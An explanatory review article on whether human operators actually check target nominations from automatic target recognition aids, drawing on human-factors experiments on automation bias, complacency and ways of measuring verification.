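# Do operators check machine target recommendations? Verification and information sampling with automated aids

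## What does an operator check when a machine nominates a target?

In research on human operators, an automated aid is a system that analyses data and gives a person an alert, a diagnosis or a recommendation. In military surveillance, one family of aids is automatic target recognition (ATR), software that detects or classifies possible targets in the output of cameras, radars and other sensors. A nomination is an aid's recommendation to treat an object, a place or a person as a target. A person then has to accept or reject it. Checking, or verifying, a nomination means consulting the raw data behind it (the imagery, sensor readings or source reports) or another source before deciding. An operator who follows the recommendation without consulting any of the raw data accepts it blindly.

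Such aids exist because armed forces collect far more data than people can look at. The US military's Maven Smart System, for example, flags objects of interest in imagery. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the think tank CSIS, cites an estimate by the satellite company Maxar that a single analyst would need 85 years to review one day's images from its satellites. Analysts remain responsible for reviewing and validating the software's labels, and CSIS says the system makes that review quick and straightforward. The review may be quick because the display is good or because analysts check very little.

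Since the early 1990s, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have measured whether operators check automation's output. Much of their most detailed evidence comes from laboratory simulations of process control, in which a participant supervises a system such as a spacecraft's air supply while an automated aid diagnoses its faults. Simulated drone missions provide some more evidence. How well this evidence applies to targeting depends on how closely nominating a target resembles diagnosing a fault.

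### From alert to decision

*Designing Decision and Collaboration Support Technology for Operators in Multi-UAV Operations Teams* (Almirao, da Silva and colleagues, 2007) sets out the steps of a nomination in unusual detail. The researchers were designing displays at MIT, in a project for Boeing, for an imagined future team that protects a convoy. Three operators each supervise several drones, and a mission commander oversees the operators. The researchers had not yet tested the displays on users, so the study describes what a check could look like, not what any operator did.

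A drone flies its search route until its onboard ATR detects a possible target. The operator gets an alert, the drone's symbol on the map turns from blue to orange, and the drone loiters over the spot. A separate panel shows the picture, the class the software assigned to the object, a confidence figure for the match, and the time since detection. Moving the mouse over the picture shows the camera's angle and range.

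The operator first judges whether the picture is good enough to support a decision. If it is, the operator decides whether it shows a target and of what class, and may consult a database or ask a colleague first. The operator then uses the panel to accept, change or veto the software's classification. A confirmed object turns red on the map. The operator sends its class, position and priority to a separate strike team, notifies the commander, and releases the drone to continue searching.

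The picture and the option to agree are in the same panel. If the operator agrees, the strike team receives the same class, position and priority whether the operator studied the picture for a minute or barely glanced at it.

The operator is also under pressure to check each nomination quickly. Checking takes time away from watching other drones, answering messages and changing routes, and the design includes a second alert for an operator who takes too long to start classifying. In *Vigilance and Automation*, a simulation study with 131 participants, Wohleber (2019) makes the more general point that supervising several drones differs from the standard laboratory test of sustained attention because the operator has to keep switching between subtasks.

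### Same image, other source, newer information

"Checking a nomination" can mean at least three different things, and they catch different errors.

The easiest check is to look at the image that the aid itself used. This works well when the software has misread a picture that a person can read correctly. If it has labelled a tractor in plain view as a rocket launcher, an attentive operator will veto the label. But because the operator and the software rely on the same image, poor resolution, an awkward angle or a well-made decoy can mislead both, and their agreement then justifies much less confidence than it seems to.

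Some of what makes an object a target is also invisible. *JP 3-60* (2018), the US joint targeting doctrine, defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that commanders are considering for engagement or other action. A picture may clearly show that an object is a lorry but not whether it carries ammunition or flour. The definition in NATO's *AJP-3.9* is broader. It includes persons and groups, and the intended effects include changes in people's attitudes and behaviour, which no camera records. Under *JP 3-60*, whoever nominates a target should supply the analytical reasoning that links it to the desired effect. To test that reasoning, an operator needs more than the frame in which the software found the object.

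An independent source can fill part of the gap. In the MIT design, the commander can request data from JSTARS, a separate airborne radar system, and the team follows incoming intelligence reports. The design's other aids are less independent. A colleague who examines the same blurred picture can give a useful second opinion but adds no new evidence about the object. The database holds pictures of similar or expected targets, which can be used to check whether the label "launcher" fits but don't show whose launcher it is or whether it is in use. Independent sources can also be wrong. A legal article, *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (international humanitarian law), warns that giving undue weight to vague or incorrect intelligence analysis can produce false confidence in an identification, and notes that misidentification accounts for some civilian casualties.

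Finally, the operator checks whether the information is still current. A nomination can be correct when the software makes it and wrong an hour later, because the vehicle has driven off or a bus has parked beside it. Looking at the original image again won't reveal the change, because it shows only the earlier moment. In Almirao and colleagues' design, the panel shows how long ago the detection took place, and the operator can ask the drone for a new picture. Ideally, surveyed areas of the map would also fade back to black as the surveillance data age.

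Checks are much more clearly defined in the laboratory. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that diagnosed its faults. To verify a diagnosis, students could click to view tank levels, flow rates and history graphs for ten seconds each. Each diagnosis had a known set of readings that settled whether it was right. By the researchers' definition, a student who opened all of them had everything needed to verify the aid completely. Targeting rarely offers such a set. An operator who opens the image has done one of several possible checks, and even an operator who does them all may still be in doubt.

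### How often is a nomination right?

Whether checking is worth the trouble depends partly on how often the aid is wrong, and the usual accuracy figures can be badly misleading about this. Suppose a drone's sensors pass over 1,000 objects, of which 100 are targets. The aid flags 90% of the targets and mistakenly flags 5% of everything else. It therefore flags 135 objects, and 45 of them, or a third, are not targets.

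| | Target | Not a target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aid nominates the object | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Aid is silent | 10 | 855 | 865 |

The aid classified 945 of the 1,000 objects correctly, an accuracy of 94.5%, but only 90 of its 135 nominations were correct. That share, 67%, is the positive predictive value (PPV). The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of the aid's "nothing here" reports that were correct, which was 855 of 865, or 98.8%.

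The gap between 94.5% and 67% arises because targets are rare. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler note in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* that Bayes' theorem gives PPV from the hit rate h, the false-alarm rate f and the base rate b, the proportion of objects that are targets.

PPV = (h × b) / (h × b + f × (1 − b))

PPV depends on how common targets are, even when the software stays the same. With 500 targets among the 1,000 objects, PPV rises to about 95%. With 10, it falls to about 15%, and more than five in six nominations are wrong. An operator who learned to trust an aid on a battlefield with many targets would trust it far too much in a town with few. This also makes experiments harder to interpret, because researchers choose how common targets are. In the study by Wiczorek and colleagues, half of the pictures contained a target.

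Compliance means acting on an aid's alarm, and reliance means taking no action because the aid is silent. In principle, compliance should depend only on the PPV and reliance only on the NPV. Wiczorek and colleagues tested this with 60 students who searched blurred grids of digits for a 3, a task the researchers likened to airport luggage screening. A red cue (alarm) or green cue (no alarm) appeared before each grid. Compliance with the red cue stayed about the same whether the green cue was right 75% or 95% of the time, as the theory requires. But false alarms also reduced reliance on the green cue. When the red cue was right only 75% of the time, students gave the green cue no weight, although it was right 90% of the time.

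Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, gave 68 participants a simulated drone collision-avoidance task. They found higher compliance with an aid prone to misses and higher reliance with an aid prone to false alarms. Compliance and reliance therefore vary separately, though not always as cleanly as the theory predicts.

Neither term describes whether the operator checked the recommendation. The students in the digit experiment saw every picture for two seconds, so a student who followed the red cue was complying but not accepting blindly. A drone operator who confirms a nomination is complying whether they studied the imagery for ten minutes or never opened it.

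An operator makes a commission error by following a wrong recommendation, and an omission error by missing something because the aid did not report it. In the worked example, an operator who accepts every nomination without checking makes 45 commission errors. One who looks only at nominations also misses 10 targets. Reviewing nominations, however carefully, can remove only commission errors. To find the 10 missed targets, somebody would have to search the 865 objects the aid did not nominate, of which only about one in 87 is a target.

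### Complacency and automation bias

Concern that people would not check automated systems arose in aviation, as cockpits gained automation that was nearly always right. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they described as the first empirical evidence that automation-induced "complacency" harms performance. Complacency here means checking or monitoring an automated system less than the situation requires, whether or not the operator is smug or lazy. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how the automation's reliability varied. A tendency to stop watching machines therefore does not explain the effect alone. Having other work to do also matters, and drone operators have many other tasks.

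A second group, around Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, started from decision-making. In *Automation bias*, they and their colleagues studied pilots of highly automated aircraft in simulated flights and used the term for errors that arise when automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". People show automation bias when they give an aid's output too much influence, either by not seeking other evidence or by discounting it. Policy writers often use the term more loosely. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines it as users' tendency to rely too much on AI systems, which doesn't specify whether they looked at anything else first.

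*Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment that shows both kinds of error. Eighty students performed flight-like tasks on a computer. They tracked a moving circle, watched gauges, and responded when their aircraft passed points on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong directive on six others. The students with the aid knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

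On the six unannounced events, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average, compared with 0.18 for students who had to monitor without one. Students with the aid also followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives. They estimated its reliability at about 82% when it was 94%, so excessive faith in the aid does not seem to be the reason. They still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without the aid. The evidence against each wrong directive was on the same screen, in instruments the students knew to be perfect, which is much more than a reviewer of drone imagery can count on. The scores do not show whether a student never looked at the gauge or looked and followed the aid anyway.

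Researchers first studied complacency and automation bias as separate topics. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed both bodies of work and argued that they overlap because both involve attention. Complacency appears when several tasks compete for an operator's attention and the operator withdraws it from the automated one. Following a decision aid without verifying its advice can involve much the same withdrawal. Reichenbach and colleagues compare the behaviour in the two cases, likening an operator who accepts a diagnosis without opening the readings to a complacent pilot who monitors an autopilot too little. The overlap is only partial, because an operator who opens every relevant reading and still follows wrong advice has made a commission error without being complacent in the sense of checking too little.

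## How can checking be measured?

To find out whether the students in Skitka's experiment looked at the gauges before following a wrong directive, researchers would have needed a record of what each student did between the aid's message and the decision.

### Readings that appear only at a click

The most detailed records of checking come from AutoCAMS, the simulated spacecraft life-support system that Reichenbach and colleagues used. It is a process-control task with no imagery or targets. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) describe it in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. Software keeps the capsule's oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within range until one of nine possible malfunctions occurs, such as a blocked valve, a leaking valve or a faulty sensor.

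When a subsystem fails, a master alarm comes on, a clock starts, and the aid displays a diagnosis. In the basic version, the operator picks a repair order from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, and someone must control the affected subsystem by hand during that time. If the order is wrong, the alarm stays red and manual control continues until a correct repair is complete. Meanwhile, the operator must record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute. These side tasks matter to the measurement because they give the operator something to do with the time saved by skipping a check.

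Each reading stays hidden until the operator clicks on it for a ten-second view, and the computer logs every click. Manzey and colleagues calculate three measures from the log, all confined to the period between the alarm and the first repair order:

- verification time, the length of that period in seconds, whether or not the order was correct;
- the share of relevant readings that the operator opened, where "relevant" covers every reading that could help to test the diagnosis;
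- the share of necessary readings that the operator opened, where "necessary" covers only those that settle whether the diagnosis is right.

An operator who opens three of four necessary readings scores 0.75 on the last measure.

Verification time is the crudest of these measures. It includes time the operator spends searching the repair menu or clicking on the icon. The study also uses almost the same interval, from the alarm to the correct repair order, to measure performance, with faster counted as better. One version of the aid carried out the whole repair once the operator confirmed the diagnosis. Students with that version reached the correct order in about 21 seconds, compared with about 28 for students with the other versions. Measured by time, they verified less, but across all faults they opened about as large a share of the necessary readings as the others did.

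Calculating that share requires knowing which readings are necessary, which Manzey and colleagues determined with a task analysis. Each malfunction has its own symptoms, but some malfunctions resemble each other, so they had to identify the readings that confirm one fault and rule out similar ones. The simplest faults require two readings, and faults of medium complexity require three or four. For the hardest, two readings leave two possible diagnoses, so the operator also has to intervene in the system twice and see how it responds. The interventions count towards the score, so for these faults an operator who only opens the two readings scores 0.5.

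Whether a study measures checking by relevant readings or only by necessary ones can change its conclusion. Suppose that six readings are relevant to a fault and four of them are necessary. An operator opens all six in the first hour but only the necessary four in the third, having learned which readings matter. Checking has fallen by a third if all relevant readings count, but it hasn't fallen if only the necessary ones do. Something like this happened in Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, where only the measure based on relevant readings declined over the session.

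A click log also has limits. It doesn't record why the operator opened a reading, which might have been to steer the oxygen supply rather than to test the diagnosis. An operator who opens everything indiscriminately scores a perfect 1.0. Most importantly, the log records that a number was on the screen for up to ten seconds, but not whether the operator took it in. Dividing the time by the number of readings gives a rough average time per reading, which Manzey and colleagues found useful for explaining errors, but it doesn't show how long the operator spent on any particular reading.

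The method also works only because the designers hid the readings. In Almirao and colleagues' panel, the picture is already in view, so the log would be the same whether an operator studied it or ignored it.

### How much checking is enough?

Calling an operator complacent implies that they checked less than the situation required. In 2000 the human-factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that nobody can make this judgement without first working out how a well-calibrated operator would sample the available information. An operator can miss a failure without being complacent. Someone watching five instruments can look at only one at a time, so even with the best possible schedule they will sometimes be looking at the wrong one when something fails. Moray and Inagaki also thought the word unfair. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes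 them as saying that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

Manzey and colleagues present the set of necessary readings in AutoCAMS as such a standard, using Moray and Inagaki's term "eutactic" for well-judged sampling. The standard is demanding because it specifies what an operator must open to be certain about one diagnosis, without accounting for the time and effort this takes. If the aid is nearly always right and the other work is urgent, an operator might sensibly settle for less than certainty, but would still score below 1.0.

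Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, modelled a flight simulation in which participants had several tasks, one of them automated, and assigned a cost to each way of dividing attention among the tasks. In their model, the best sampling strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. They then applied the model to data from earlier experiments, in which poor overall detection of failures had looked like complacency. Participants whose automation was constantly and highly reliable had monitored less efficiently than they could have. But their monitoring became more efficient as the session went on, whereas growing complacency should have made it less efficient.

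Target nominations rarely come with a known set of decisive readings, so any measure of the share of "necessary" evidence that operators open would depend heavily on who decided which evidence was necessary.

### Leaving one task to look at another

Researchers can also record checking by putting the raw data on a separate display, so that the operator has to stop other work to see it. Schuler (2024) did this in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Michigan, with 125 students in a simulated drone surveillance mission. The simulation is closer to targeting than AutoCAMS is, though much simpler than real surveillance.

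Each student completed 100 ten-second trials. Each trial began with a tracking task, in which the student used a joystick to hold a drifting green circle over a cross-hair. An aid then announced, by sound and on screen, whether a threat was present. The student could report a threat at once by pulling the trigger, do nothing, or switch to a second display with four images from the drones. A threat was a human figure in one of these images. Only one display was visible at a time, and each switch took half a second.

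After an alarm, a student could do one of three things, and their probabilities add up to 1:

P(reports a threat without looking) + P(reports no threat without looking) + P(looks at the images) = 1

Schuler calls it "blind compliance" when a student reports a threat without looking at the images, "blind non-compliance" when the student ignores the alarm without looking, and "cross-checking" when the student looks at the images. If a student hears 20 alarms, reports a threat without looking after ten, ignores one and looks at the images after nine, the rates are 50% blind compliance, 5% blind non-compliance and 45% cross-checking. The same categories apply when the aid reports no threat. Researchers can count blind acceptance with this method, whereas they usually have to infer it.

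An average of these rates doesn't show how individuals behave. A group that checks 45% of alarms might consist of people who each check about half, or of some who check nearly all and others who check almost none. These two groups would need different remedies, so Schuler also counted the students who responded the same way to at least 90% of alarms.

Because looking at the images meant neglecting the tracking task, Schuler could also estimate how much checking lowered tracking scores. Students could earn up to ten points per trial for tracking and five for a correct decision about the threat. They earned an average of 3.97 more tracking points on trials without a check than on trials with one.

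That figure is a useful approximation of how much checking hurts tracking, but the students chose when to check, so the two sets of trials may differ in other ways. If weaker trackers checked more often, for example, the figure would overstate the effect. It also leaves out the points lost on the other task, where students lost half a point for each second they took to report a threat correctly. A student who reported a threat after four seconds of looking earned three points instead of five.

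The record of each check is also less detailed than in AutoCAMS. A switch to the second display counts as a check whether the student examined all four images or glanced at one. The images were always accurate and contained nothing designed to distract, so a student who looked properly could find the correct answer.

### Following the eyes

When the aid's cue and the imagery are both on view, eye tracking can show which of them the operator used, but clicks and switches cannot. A camera-based tracker records where on the screen the eyes point, and the researchers divide the screen into regions, such as the aid's cue, the sensor image and the message window. A fixation is a brief pause of the eyes on one spot. Dwell time is how long the gaze stays within a region, and a transition is a move from one region to another. If an operator sees a cue, looks at the image for several seconds and only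 then confirms, the eye movements look like a check, whereas going straight from the cue to the "confirm" button is a sign of blind acceptance.

Measuring checking with eye tracking requires a display that separates the aid from the imagery. In *Understanding Reliance and Trust in Decision Aids for UAV Target Identification*, Rogers and Khasawneh (2019) studied how much operators of simulated drones depended on an aid that flagged targets. An earlier study by Lu and Sarter had placed the aid in the same region as the imagery, so a fixation there could have been on either. Rogers and Khasawneh moved the aid to its own part of the display. Thirty students searched for red dots in the terrain below their drones during 20-minute missions, with an aid that caught either 90% or 50% of the dots. The main measure was the total time students spent looking at the drone views, which was longer with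 the 50% aid.

Total time on the imagery is an ambiguous measure of checking, however, because the students were searching for targets themselves as well as responding to the aid's cues. A fixation on the drone view could belong to either activity, and looking for targets that the aid had missed does not test a nomination. Rogers and Khasawneh also suggest that the size of the search area and students' freedom to move the drones' view may have lengthened the fixations. To isolate checking, a researcher would need to count how often the gaze moved to the flagged spot between a cue and the response to it.

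Even a perfect sequence shows only where the operator looked. People look longer at things that are prominent, conveniently placed or hard to make out. They can also notice something at the edge of vision without fixating on it, or miss something even when they fixate on it. Manzey and colleagues cite a simulator study by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens in which airline pilots looked at their autopilot's mode indicator and still made errors about the mode.

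### Stopping the task to ask

Researchers have to question operators to find out whether they took in what was on the screen. Manzey and colleagues did this in their second experiment, in which 88 engineering students used the AutoCAMS simulation. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. As soon as a student had accepted or rejected it, the simulation stopped and a questionnaire appeared, with questions about what the aid had diagnosed, which readings the student had opened to test the diagnosis, and how the critical readings had compared with each other.

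Both the click log and the questionnaire answers are needed to distinguish three cases in which a student accepts a wrong diagnosis. If the log shows that the student did not open all the necessary readings, the check was incomplete. If the student opened them all but cannot report what they showed, Manzey and colleagues classify the case as looking without seeing. If the student opened them all and correctly reports that they contradicted the diagnosis, the student discounted the evidence.

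Recall has well-known weaknesses. A student who gives the wrong answer may have seen the reading and forgotten it, or may be reconstructing it from the diagnosis, assuming that the flow must have been normal if the aid blamed a certain valve. Manzey and colleagues found that only four of the 77 students who caught the error failed to recall all the readings they had checked, so forgetting within seconds was not common. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because students who have just spotted a contradiction have good reason to remember it.

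The method also yields little data per participant. A researcher can surprise each participant with the questions only once, because afterwards the participant will memorise readings in case the questions return. Manzey and colleagues told every student to expect five blocks of work, so that nobody would anticipate the end. Only 11 of the 88 then accepted the wrong diagnosis, so all the experiment's evidence about why people do so comes from those 11.

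### Wrong advice, agreement and trust

Many studies record none of this and infer checking from results. In the best version of this approach, researchers plant an error in the aid's advice. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, the aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one, and the researchers counted how many participants followed the wrong diagnosis. In a comparison group with no aid, 13 of 14 trained students diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the readings were clear enough for them to interpret.

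Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, but the click log shows that 11 of those 18 had opened every necessary reading. Accepting a planted error is therefore good evidence that a review failed, but researchers can't tell much from it about how the review failed. Each error also gives only one yes-or-no result per person, and researchers can't simply plant more, because students who had caught the aid in a mistake went on to check it more thoroughly. Anyone who audits human reviewers with planted errors faces the same difficulty.

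The rate at which operators agree with an aid is far weaker evidence. Suppose 90 of 100 nominations are correct. A reviewer who studies every image, accepts the 90 and rejects the other ten has an agreement rate of 90%. A reviewer who opens no images and rejects ten nominations at random has the same rate, but lets through about nine of the ten wrong ones. Schuler describes a similar pattern in practice, called probability matching, in which people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are right. Schuler also points out that people who can always see the truth will agree more with a better aid because it is right more often. A rising agreement rate may therefore mean that reviewers have stopped looking, that the software has improved, or both.

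Trust questionnaires measure an attitude, which does not always match behaviour. Rogers and Khasawneh found only moderate correlations between students' trust ratings and how much they relied on the aid. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, the aid gave one group a wrong diagnosis early on. Their trust dropped sharply and then slowly recovered as the aid gave correct diagnoses again, but they continued to open nearly all the necessary readings. Schuler asked for a trust rating after every trial and found no significant change in trust over the session, although the rate of checking did change.

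Few studies record checking directly. Schuler searched for experiments in which people used an imperfect aid while doing a second task, and pooled the results of 22 studies. Twelve of them reported how often people complied with an alarm without checking it, but only three reported how often people checked.

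## Do operators examine the imagery when a target aid advises them?

Only a few published experiments give people an aid that points out possible targets in imagery and then measure how they respond. Most keep the imagery on view throughout, so participants don't have to open it, but they can still fail to look at it properly. The researchers usually record participants' answers but not how they examine the imagery. The experiments show fairly clearly that an aid changes which objects people call targets, but give much less evidence about how carefully people examine those objects first.

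### Expert analysts and marked radar images

In 2007, Setter, Marciano and colleagues tested how an aid's reliability affected the way 12 expert image analysts from the Israeli Air Force read synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images (*The Effects of the Reliability of an Automatic Target Recognition System*). These analysts are among the study participants who most resemble real reviewers of nominations. SAR is a long-range airborne radar that produces detailed images, which don't look like photographs and are hard to interpret. For each test image, the researchers planted 10 to 18 objects, a mix of targets and distractors, in a background scene and arranged them according to common combat doctrines. The analysts clicked on every object they took for a target.

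In three blocks of 12 images, red rectangles surrounded the objects that a simulated ATR had picked out. The aid's PPV, the share of rectangles that were correct, was 80%, 50% or 33% depending on the block, and the analysts knew the figure. Each block had a counterpart with the same images mirrored and no rectangles, so the researchers could compare the same analysts with and without the aid on equally difficult images.

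| Share of rectangles that were right | Targets marked, no aid | Targets marked, with aid | Distractors marked, no aid | Distractors marked, with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 57.6% | 71.0% | 17.7% | 27.3% |
| 50% | 69.1% | 68.6% | 23.6% | 23.3% |
| 33% | 65.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 20.8% |

With the 80% aid, the analysts found more targets but also marked more distractors. Marks on distractors rose proportionally more, so a smaller share of the analysts' marks were correct with the aid than without it, whatever the mix of targets and distractors in the images. If the two were equally common, that share would fall from about 76% to 72%.

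The 33% aid had the opposite effect. The analysts marked fewer distractors but also missed about 13 more targets in every hundred than when working alone. A poor aid whose record is disclosed can therefore do harm even when nobody follows it blindly.

Setter and colleagues concluded that the aid had changed how willing the analysts were to mark an object, and had not changed how well they could tell targets from distractors. Researchers separate the two with a measure from signal detection theory called d′ ("d-prime"):

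d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of targets marked, and the false-alarm rate is the share of distractors marked. z(p) is the value below which a proportion p of a standard normal distribution falls. An analyst who marks targets and distractors equally often has a d′ of zero. If an analyst only becomes more willing to mark things, both rates rise and d′ stays about the same. The averages for the 80% block fit this pattern, giving a d′ of about 1.12 without the aid and 1.16 with it.

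The d′ values that Setter and colleagues report are mostly higher than those implied by the averaged hit and false-alarm rates, probably because they calculated d′ for each analyst before averaging. For the 80% block, their columns give 1.581 without the aid and 1.789 with it, but the printed difference is −0.208. The other two blocks have the same sign error, so either the differences or the column headings are reversed. If the headings are correct, d′ rose by 0.208 with the 80% aid, fell by 0.062 with the 50% aid and rose by 0.251 with the 33% aid. The last rise is hard to reconcile with the averaged rates, which imply a fall from about 1.06 to 0.87. They found no significant effect of reliability on the d′ differences, but a test with only 12 analysts could easily have missed a moderate effect.

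The size of the gain from the 80% aid is also uncertain. The analysts marked 71.0% of targets with that aid, only slightly more than the 68.6% they marked with the 50% aid. The gain looks large because they had marked only 57.6% in the unaided images used as the comparison for the 80% block, well below their unaided scores in the other two blocks. The comparison is fair in principle, because mirror images should be as hard as the originals, but this unusually low baseline could account for much of the gain.

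We can't tell from the analysts' marks whether they examined the objects inside the rectangles. An analyst unsure whether a smudge is a launcher might look at it properly and then mark it because it is inside a rectangle, and such rectangles are right four times in five. This is a sensible use of the aid. But an analyst who marked every rectangle without studying its contents would also find more targets and mark more distractors. Setter and colleagues don't report the time per object or separate results for objects inside and outside the rectangles. The separate results would have helped a good deal, because extra false alarms found only inside rectangles would mean the analysts were following the aid's particular errors, while extra false alarms spread over the whole image would mean they had simply become less strict.

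Setter and colleagues thought the shift could even be useful. If an ATR gave an accurate confidence figure for each object, analysts would be lenient where that was justified, and would find more targets without marking more distractors.

Later evidence is less encouraging. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality*, a doctoral dissertation at Old Dominion University, Spain (2009) asked 115 participants to look for hidden enemy targets in simulated SAR images. Some participants had no aid, while others received advice from an imperfect aid with a stated confidence of 75%, 50% or 25%. Spain also presented the aid as either an expert or a novice system and varied how distorted the images were.

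In Spain's study, participants made more false alarms as the aid's stated confidence rose, and more when the aid was supposedly an expert. Both effects were strongest when the image was poor. This is partly reasonable, because other information is worth more when the image is hard to make out. But it also means that the aid had the most influence when looking at the image was least likely to expose a mistake. Participants also did not work out analytically what the confidence figures implied, and their trust was inappropriate when the stated confidence was low. Like Setter and colleagues, Spain recorded answers and ratings, so the results show how participants complied with the aid, not whether they checked the image.

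### Following an arrow to the wrong object

Some newer aids put the cue into the user's view of the world, and these seem harder to resist than a rectangle on a still image. Warden, Wickens and colleagues (2023), in *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support*, tested 56 psychology students wearing a HoloLens 2, a headset that overlays computer graphics on the real scene. The US Office of Naval Research supported the work. The objects in the task were 48 small constructions of coloured toy blocks, placed around a room on the floor, a table and a shelf.

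In each trial, a student studied a picture of an object for five seconds and then searched for it. Sometimes the student had no cue, and at other times the headset showed an arrow pointing to the target, a small map with the target highlighted, or an icon that kept the target's picture in view without revealing its location. The cue was always right for half of the students and wrong on 17% of trials for the other half. On those trials, the target was not in the room and the cue led to a similar object that differed in two respects, such as colour and shape. The students who received wrong cues knew that the cues might be unreliable and that they could select a plain blue block to report that the target was absent.

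The researchers use a simple model to explain why a cue saves time. Someone who inspects n objects one by one, spends T seconds on each and on average finds the target halfway through needs

search time = a + nT/2

where a covers confirming that the candidate is the target and making the response. A perfect arrow reduces the number of objects to one, so the time falls to a + T. With 48 objects and the researchers' estimate of 0.4 seconds for each, the search itself takes nearly ten seconds, and the arrow did save about ten. In the model all of the saving comes from the search, and the confirmation, which is the check, stays as long as before.

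Students chose correctly 89% of the time when the arrow was right, but only 13% of the time when it was wrong. With the icon, accuracy fell less, from 80% to 43%. The map gave nearly the same pattern as the arrow. The arrow and the map, which were the fastest cues to use, therefore misled students most when they were wrong.

Warden and colleagues infer from response times that students usually followed the wrong cue blindly. Students who rejected a wrong arrow took 41 seconds on average, and those who followed it took 11. Across the three cue types, students rejected the wrong cue on 23% of trials. They answered on the other 77% about as quickly as students whose cues were always right.

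The inference is plausible, but the times don't measure checking directly. A student who noticed that the cued object was wrong would probably search the rest of the room before concluding that the target was missing, so much of the 41 seconds may have been spent searching rather than examining the cued object. The figure also rests on only about seven responses, which is 13% of the 56 trials with wrong arrows (two for each of the 28 students in the unreliable group).

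The students had to look straight at an object to select it, so they did not accept the cue blindly in the strict sense. But many apparently did not compare the object closely with the picture they had studied. That comparison was harder with the arrow, because students had to remember the picture, whereas the icon kept it in front of them. The difference between 13% and 43% could therefore reflect less careful checking, a harder check, or some of each. Designers may be able to address either problem by showing a reference picture beside the object the aid has picked out.

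Even the students whose cues were always right did not always follow them. Their average accuracy was 92%, when following every cue would have given 100%. A person who checks a correct recommendation can reject it by mistake, and an experiment that plants only wrong advice cannot measure how often this happens.

The finding extends beyond students and toy blocks. Warden and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Yeh and Wickens, in which soldiers searched for enemy targets with a cue that was right 85% of the time. Compared with a hand-held display, an arrow in a headset helped them more when the cue was right and misled them more when it pointed to something that was not a target. The headset cue also made them less likely to notice high-priority threats that the aid had not marked. Operators who follow an arrow may therefore examine the cued object poorly and barely examine the rest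 of the scene.

### Where drone operators look

Several researchers have recorded eye movements during simulated drone missions, which shows more directly what people examine. Lu and Sarter's participants monitored six video feeds for specified targets with an aid that was either 95% or 50% reliable. They looked more often and for longer at the less reliable aid. Rogers and Khasawneh adapted the task and, as described earlier, found that students spent more time on the drone views when the aid caught 50% of the targets than when it caught 90%.

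Both results suggest that people look at the imagery more when they have reason to doubt the aid. But in the second experiment, students with the 90% aid were told in a briefing that their drones carried new sensors, while those with the 50% aid were told that theirs were old or worn out. The students with the poorer aid may therefore have looked longer in response to the briefing as much as to the aid's performance. Lu and Sarter varied the aid's reliability and the information about it separately, giving the information to only some participants, and found that it could itself change how people searched.

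The published results from Rogers and Khasawneh are also preliminary. They cover only missions with four drones, because data collection was still under way. Students looked significantly longer with the 50% aid, but the results don't include viewing times, so the size of the difference is unknown. Students with the better aid tagged targets more successfully, and those with the 50% aid reported more frustration but no greater workload on the other measures. Students with the 50% aid also had more missed dots to find for themselves, which could explain the longer looking without any extra checking.

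*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) did more to separate how pilots checked the raw data after an alert from how they checked it when there had been none. The aid monitored the drone's systems and did not nominate targets, so the raw data were gauges, and pilots had to neglect the imagery to check them.

Thirty-nine student pilots flew a simulated drone to a series of locations and used its camera to answer questions, such as which weapons stood on the south side of a building. On the way, they searched the ground for small camouflaged targets and watched the gauges for system failures. One group had no aid. The others had an aid that sounded an alert for failures and was either perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. Both imperfect aids were 60% reliable by the researchers' count. Pilots with an aid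 knew whether it was perfect and, if not, whether it tended towards false alarms or misses.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Prone to false alarms | Prone to misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of gaze on the gauges, quiet periods | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Share of gaze on the ground imagery, quiet periods | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
| Time to first look at the gauges, busy periods | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
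| Failures detected, busy periods | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

The time to the first look starts at the alert for pilots with an aid and at the failure itself for pilots without one.

The perfect aid cut the pilots' attention to the gauges by more than half but did not eliminate it. Pilots whose aid was prone to misses watched the gauges much more than pilots with no aid, presumably because they could not take the absence of an alert to mean that nothing had failed. The extra watching did not help them detect more failures. In busy periods, pilots with either of the imperfect aids caught far fewer failures than pilots with no aid, perhaps because they had left part of the monitoring to an aid that could not do it reliably.

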